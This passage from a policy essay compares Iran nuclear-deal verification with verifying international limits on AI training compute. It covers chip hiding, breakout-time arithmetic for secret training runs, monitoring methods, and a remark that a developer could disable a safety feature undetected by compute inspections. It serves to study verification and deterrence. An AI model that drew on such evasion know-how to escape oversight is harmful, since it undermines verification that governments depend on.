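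The draft's preamble and first article follow the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a legal precedent. Scher and colleagues treat such precedents as evidence that governments can adopt a measure, and give separate reasons for expecting it to work on AI.

### Evidence after the equipment has gone

Inspectors swipe surfaces for uranium particles, and a laboratory measures the particles' isotopes. These measurements can show whether someone enriched the uranium, and how far, even after the centrifuges are gone.

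Nuclear material leaves particles that inspectors can detect after it has been moved, so the deal's 24-day limit on access disputes was less risky than it sounds. Computing leaves no such particles, so the same delay would be much more damaging in an AI agreement. A state could move its chips and leave only a building with a large power supply and cooling equipment. An inspector might conclude that the building had held computers, but could not tell what they had computed. Baker would have many inspections take place at random times and on short notice to prevent cover-ups.

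Finding a hidden nuclear facility is strong evidence of wrongdoing, because states seldom have a peaceful reason to hide one. An unreported data centre is weaker evidence, since it could belong to a bank or a video service, or to a company that misunderstood the rules.

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* surveys several substitutes that a government could use without the suspected state's permission. One is to monitor electricity, because the energy entering a data centre gives a rough estimate of how much computing it can do. According to the paper, such estimates may reveal only large violations. How large depends on the limit, as the table shows for H100 chips. Each H100 draws up to about 700 watts, and the table doubles this to account for cooling and other equipment. Chips rarely reach their full speed, so real runs would need more of them.

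| Compute limit (FLOP) | H100s needed to reach it in a year | Power needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 32 | 45 kilowatts |
| 10²⁵ | 320 | 450 kilowatts |
| 10²⁶ | 3,200 | 4.5 megawatts |
| 10²⁷ | 32,000 | 45 megawatts |

A site that draws 45 megawatts needs a substantial grid connection or its own power station, but one that draws 45 kilowatts uses about as much as 40 American homes and would be hard to distinguish from ordinary businesses.

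Commercial satellites can make out details smaller than a metre, including specialised cooling units, and infrared sensors can detect the heat from a large cluster. The IAEA already uses satellite images to check states' declarations and plan its visits. For AI, an image could identify a building worth asking about, but a determined state could disguise the signs or spread its chips over several smaller sites. Customs and banking records might show that a country had bought more chips than its declared data centres could use, but they would not cover domestically made chips.

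Whistleblowers can reveal what a building is for, which neither heat nor power use can do. The survey's model is a US Securities and Exchange Commission programme that pays informants 10–30% of the penalties that result from their information. In 2016, three people revealed that the bank Merrill Lynch had misused customers' money, and they shared $83 million from a $415 million settlement. American law protected those informants against a private company. Someone reporting a secret government project would take a much greater risk, and the government could cut staff off from the outside world. The survey suggests regular interviews in person, but inspectors can only arrange those with people they know about.

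Each of these methods is weak by itself, so combining evidence as the IAEA does may be more useful than any single tool. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) examines 24 tools that the agency uses to evaluate national nuclear programmes. IAEA analysts compare what a state reports with what inspectors find and with other information, such as news, trade data and reports from other governments. One tool is a database that collects public documents, images and social media posts twice a day. Software labels each item and estimates its relevance, and analysts correct the labels and discard what they don't need.

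Krawec rates a similar database for AI as highly feasible, because independent researchers could build one without anyone's permission. Krawec gives voluntary reporting by AI companies a medium rating and compulsory inventories of data-centre hardware a low one, because no international body has the power to demand such inventories. The IAEA tools that are easiest to copy would therefore produce leads on undeclared chips and data centres, but Baker's scheme depends on the inventories, which would require an international agreement.

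### How much doubt to accept

Even a well-run combination of these methods would leave some chance that a secret data centre existed. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) argues that governments have to make a political decision about how much of that doubt to accept. His example is the 1963 negotiation over a complete ban on nuclear tests. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so the two sides discussed on-site inspections. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three a year, and the United States asked for seven. Neither figure was a scientific result. The treaty signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

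Negotiators on AI could face a similar argument over how many suspected data centres each side may inspect, or how many chips can be missing from the register before a state has to explain why. Daley doubts that better technology would settle such an argument, because improving one part of a verification system can make another worse. For example, better software for analysing monitoring data would help inspectors detect more violations, but it would also help them infer more of the inspected state's secrets. If that state responds by sharing less, doubts about its compliance grow, and opponents of the agreement can use them to demand more access.

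This problem seems most serious for challenge inspections, since a suspected site may well be military. It matters less for factory counters, which show how many chips a company makes but nothing about the models trained on them, and for satellites, which can be used without the other side's consent.

In 2021, the IAEA had not finished evaluating whether there was undeclared nuclear material or activity in 60 of the 132 states that had both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol in force. The figures were similar before the pandemic. A compute limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would leave far less room for such uncertainty, because a few dozen missing chips could be enough to exceed it within a year.

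## Breakout time, enforcement and withdrawal from the deal

Detecting a violation is useful only if other governments still have time to respond. The negotiators of the Iran deal measured that time as breakout time, which is how long Iran would need to enrich enough uranium for one bomb after deciding to break the limits. They aimed for a year. Jon Wolfsthal, a former White House official, later explained that this would give other countries enough time to organise a response.

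### How the deal kept Iran a year from a bomb

Breakout time is the remaining enrichment work divided by the rate at which the centrifuges can do it. The caps on Iran's stockpile and enrichment level kept the remaining work large, and the cap on centrifuges kept the rate low.

The enrichment level matters most when the stock is large. In the earlier example of 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, a plant starting from 3.67% must still remove about 183 atoms to reach 90%. From 20% it must remove only 27, and from 60% only four. A country with a large stock at 60% could therefore reach 90% quickly, even with a small plant.

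The table gives official US estimates from two Congressional Research Service reports, *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026) and *Iran's Nuclear Program*.

| Period | Time to enrich enough uranium for one bomb |
|---|---|
| Before the deal | 2 to 3 months |
| While Iran kept to the deal | At least 1 year |
| March 2022 | As little as 1 week |
| May 2025 | Probably less than 1 week |
| After the strikes of June 2025 | Unclear |

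The one-year margin was temporary. Some of the limits were due to expire from January 2026, and breakout time would then have started to fall. State Department officials said breakout time would also have been under a year if Iran had returned to the original limits after breaking them, because it had by then learned to run better centrifuges. An AI agreement would have a similar problem, because a state that improved its algorithms during a lapse could return to the same number of chips and still be closer to a dangerous model.

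Breakout time is also a narrow measure. It covers only the time needed to produce enough uranium gas for one bomb and leaves out the work of building the weapon, as the Arms Control Association's *Understanding Breakout Calculations* points out. In 2015, US intelligence estimated that this work would take Iran about a year, though Iran could do it while enriching uranium. The deal's one-year breakout figure also assumed that Iran would use its declared plants, but American officials thought Iran was more likely to use secret ones. One State Department official told the Congressional Research Service that the figure was useful for structuring the negotiations and for "selling it politically".

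### Breakout time for a training run

The same division works for a compute limit:

time = limit / (chips × speed × utilisation)

Suppose each chip can perform 10¹⁵ FLOP a second and a training run achieves 40% of that top speed, a share known as utilisation. A state that diverted 100,000 chips to a secret run would reach a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP in about 29 days. With 10,000 chips, it would need about 290 days.

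| Chips diverted | Limit of 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁵ | 10²⁶ | 10²⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 29 days | 290 days | 8 years | 79 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 290 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days | 290 days |
| 1 million | 42 minutes | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days |

A cheating state could start its run just after an inspection, so the breakout time must exceed the interval between inspections plus the time inspectors need to analyse their findings and governments need to respond. With a breakout time of a year, monthly inspections would leave about 11 months for a response. Monthly inspections of chips, as in Shavit's example, would leave almost no time if a state diverted 100,000 chips under a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP. Weekly inspections would leave about 22 days. Where the table gives a breakout time in hours, visits could not be frequent enough, and inspectors would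 need continuous monitoring with automatic alarms.

Negotiators could instead lengthen the breakout time by limiting how many chips a state may have, as the Iran deal did with centrifuges. This would cost much more with chips, because companies earn money from their AI chips every day, whereas Iran could store its surplus centrifuges without losing much income.

A partly trained model is comparable to enriched uranium. If a state had legally trained a model with 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, it would need only another 10²⁵ to reach a limit of 10²⁶, and 100,000 chips could do that in three days. This would violate Shavit's rule that every run must start from random weights, but inspectors would have very little time to catch it. A developer can also start using a model soon after training it, so there may be no equivalent of the year that Iran needed to build a weapon.

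Brundage argued in June 2025, during the bombing of Iran, that some AI breakouts could be much faster still. He expects inspectors to manage fairly well with the ten largest data centres, which each cost billions of dollars, but to find the hundred largest much harder to track and the thousand largest even harder.

Brundage calls the remaining uncertainty a "last mile" problem. In Iran, outsiders broadly agreed about the enrichment programme, but the United States and Israel apparently disagreed about whether Iran had decided to build a weapon. In AI, inspectors might know all about a company's data centre without knowing that the company had switched off an important safety feature to speed up automated AI research. Brundage considers it plausible, but not certain, that such a change could take hours, minutes or even seconds, and adds that the most dangerous activities may take months.

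Brundage's example, switching off a safeguard, wouldn't breach a compute limit because it requires no new training run. Inspectors who measured only training compute would therefore miss it, however often they visited. He hopes that AI auditors trusted by all sides could help, but says nobody knows which risks they could cover.

### From the American withdrawal to the war of 2026

President Donald Trump announced in May 2018 that the United States was leaving the deal. His administration objected that the deal did too little to restrict Iran's nuclear programme and did not cover its ballistic missiles or its role in regional conflicts. Some critics also thought Iran could still hide nuclear work from inspectors. According to *Governing dual-use technologies*, IAEA reports showed that Iran kept to the deal at first, then complied less as American sanctions tightened.

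From July 2019, the IAEA verified that Iran was exceeding the deal's limits. Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol in February 2021 and began enriching uranium to 60% two months later. In June 2025, Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be operating (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*). The IAEA withdrew its inspectors from Iran, which has not let them return to the bombed sites.

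Britain, France and Germany then used snapback, the deal's procedure for restoring UN sanctions. A state in the deal could start it by notifying the Security Council of a serious breach. The Council had 30 days to pass a resolution that kept the sanctions lifted, and if it didn't, they returned automatically. Any Western permanent member could therefore ensure their return by vetoing the resolution, and Russia and China could not use their own vetoes to prevent it.

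The United States tried to use snapback in August 2020, but most Council members held that it had lost the right when it left the deal. The three European governments gave notice on 28 August 2025, less than two months before the procedure was due to expire. Resolutions to keep the sanctions lifted and to delay their return both failed, and the sanctions came back on 28 September. Iran, Russia and China rejected the move as invalid. Snapback prevented a veto from blocking the sanctions' return, but it included no means of making Russia and China apply them.

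The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. A ceasefire followed on 8 April, and on 18 June the United States and Iran signed the Islamabad memorandum. It gave them 60 days to negotiate a final agreement on the nuclear programme and sanctions, according to Xinhua's *Tehran never leaves negotiating table, ready to engage in talks* (2026).

Within days the two sides disagreed about what the memorandum meant for inspections. The United States announced that Iran would invite the inspectors back (Agence France-Presse, *Iran agrees to invite IAEA inspectors back, says US*, 2026). On the same day, Iran's spokesman denied that Iran had made any new commitments, according to the Iranian state broadcaster PressTV (*Iran to continue IAEA cooperation under existing framework, SNSC decision*, 2026). The head of the IAEA, Rafael Grossi, said that the memorandum required access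 (The Jerusalem Post, *IAEA says US-Iran deal gives inspectors access to Iran*). An Iranian diplomat replied that inspectors could visit the nuclear sites only after a final deal (Yamaguchi and Gambrell, *Iranian diplomat says nuclear site inspections will only come after final deal*, 2026).

Iran suspended all its commitments under the memorandum in July and accused the United States of violating it first, according to ProPakistani's *Iran Suspends Islamabad MoU* (2026). The negotiating period ended on 17 August without an agreement.

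In early December 2026 there was still no deal, and inspectors still had no access to the bombed sites. Murphy reports that in the most recent quarter they inspected only the undamaged Bushehr power plant. The IAEA estimates that Iran had about 441 kg of uranium enriched to as much as 60% before the June 2025 strikes, and the agency has been unable to verify that stock since then.

The IAEA's November report noted regular vehicle traffic at the tunnels in Isfahan where Iran probably keeps its enriched uranium, according to the Arms Control Association's *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (2026). IAEA head Rafael Grossi also raised concerns about an enrichment plant in the same complex, which Iran told the agency about in June 2025. Inspectors were due to visit the plant on the day Israel attacked, and they have never seen it.

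Iran told the IAEA in November that talks on monitoring could not proceed while it faced military threats, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). Xinhua's *Trump says U.S. no longer seeking agreement with Iran* (2026) reports that Trump said on 1 December the United States was no longer seeking an agreement. Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, responded that diplomacy was still possible if the Americans were sincere.

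### Inspectors and enforcement

Wasil (2024), in *Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?*, uses the American withdrawal to separate verification from enforcement, which people often combine when they propose such an agency. Inspectors can establish facts that many governments accept, but the IAEA cannot punish anyone, so enforcement depends on what the major powers want.

Wasil finds the same weakness in the body that enforces the ban on chemical weapons. That body suspended some of Syria's privileges in 2021 for violating the ban, but Russia's support for Syria blocked stronger measures in the Security Council. Wasil concludes that an AI agreement should aim to gain time for safety research, since no government can count on permanent compliance. He also wrote in November 2024 that the Iran deal had not fully dissolved, but snapback made that judgement out of date less than a year later.

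Brundage reaches a similar conclusion from the bombing of Iran. The war happened even though the IAEA had access and credibility, the two qualities he considers essential for an AI equivalent, and hardly anyone doubted its main findings. He still favours an "IAEA for AI" because it could give rivals confidence that everyone was meeting basic safety standards, but he doesn't expect it to settle what happens when a state rejects the rules.

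Supporters of the deal reply that this history is not evidence against its inspections. The Arms Control Association's *Assessing the Islamabad MOU and the U.S.-Iran Nuclear Negotiations* (2026) describes the deal as effective and verifiable, and stresses that Trump left even though Iran was complying. Brundage concedes that the crisis might not have happened if the deal had still been in force.

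The timing supports the reply. Iran did not exceed the limits until more than a year after the American withdrawal, and inspectors noticed when it did. The Trump administration's main complaints were about what the deal allowed or left out. Still, all the parties took part for less than two and a half years, which is too short to show how well the inspection system would have detected a patient attempt to cheat. Iran also had reasons to comply for as long as sanctions relief lasted.

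An interruption in inspections like the one in Iran since June 2025 would also do more damage to an AI agreement than to a nuclear one. If Iran lets the inspectors return, they can weigh and measure whatever uranium is still there. In an interruption of the same length, a year and a half, 100,000 chips could complete about 19 training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP, and counting the chips afterwards would not reveal any of those runs.

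The strikes may also make governments more reluctant to declare their sites. A government that feared an attack might see the list of chip locations in Baker's scheme as a target list, even if it did not intend to cheat.

### One weaker state or several strong ones

Under the Iran deal, Iran limited its nuclear programme and the other parties lifted sanctions without limiting their own programmes. They could also threaten to restore those sanctions with little harm to themselves. An agreement between the United States and China would have to restrict both countries, and each has a veto in the Security Council. Neither is likely to accept a committee in which the other side's allies could outvote it, as Western governments could outvote Iran in the deal's Joint Commission.

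In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) considers the 1991 START treaty perhaps the closest precedent for a compute limit. Under START, the two strongest nuclear powers accepted similar limits and inspected each other. A joint commission settled disputes by consensus. The treaty required six months' notice of withdrawal, while the Iran deal set no notice period.

Finke recommends four months' notice for an AI agreement between NATO members and China, partly because that is how long the fastest large data centre took to build. The signatories would have time to respond if a state outside the agreement began to catch up. But a notice period only helps against a state that leaves openly. A state that cheated with 100,000 chips could finish a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in one month.

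An AI agreement that limits both sides gives each a stronger reason to stay. When the United States left the Iran deal, Iran kept to the limits for another year, so the United States did not immediately lose what it had gained. A rival AI power could resume its own training as soon as the other side left.

Gan models this threat in an agreement to pause AI development, with one country six months behind the other. If the follower cheated at the start of the pause, it would catch up with the leader in 12 months. But both countries keep adding computing power, which doubles every six months in the example, so a follower that waited two years before cheating would need only 5.7 months. As the time to respond shrinks, deterring a violation takes more monitoring, and after about 19 months it takes more than the two countries are willing to accept.

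The inputs are illustrative, so the exact dates mean little, but the formula above gives the same effect. If a state's stock of chips doubles every six months and it diverts the same share, its breakout time falls from 29 days to about seven after a year. Iran's breakout time stayed near a year because the deal capped its centrifuges as well as its enrichment. A compute limit without a cap on chips would not stop breakout time from shrinking as the state's stock grew.

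A follower with as much computing power as the leader would catch up sooner, in 4.4 months in Gan's example, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. The leader's threat to resume development also has to be credible. In one version of the model, a race carries an 80% risk of catastrophe, so the leader would rather stay paused than respond to cheating. The threat becomes credible only after six months of safety research have made a race less dangerous. The countries that restored sanctions on Iran did not face a comparable risk.

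START is the better model for the leading AI powers, but its successor, New START, also failed for political reasons. Russia stopped allowing inspections in August 2022 and suspended its participation in February 2023, citing Western support for Ukraine. Russia and the United States both said they would keep to the limits on warheads and missiles, but neither could send inspectors to check. The treaty expired in 2026.

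The Iran deal may be a better model for cases where the leading powers want to restrict a third country that depends on them for chips. They could offer access to chips in return for limits and inspections, and cut off new supplies if the country broke the rules. Cutting off supplies would slow a future build-up, but the country would keep the chips it already had.
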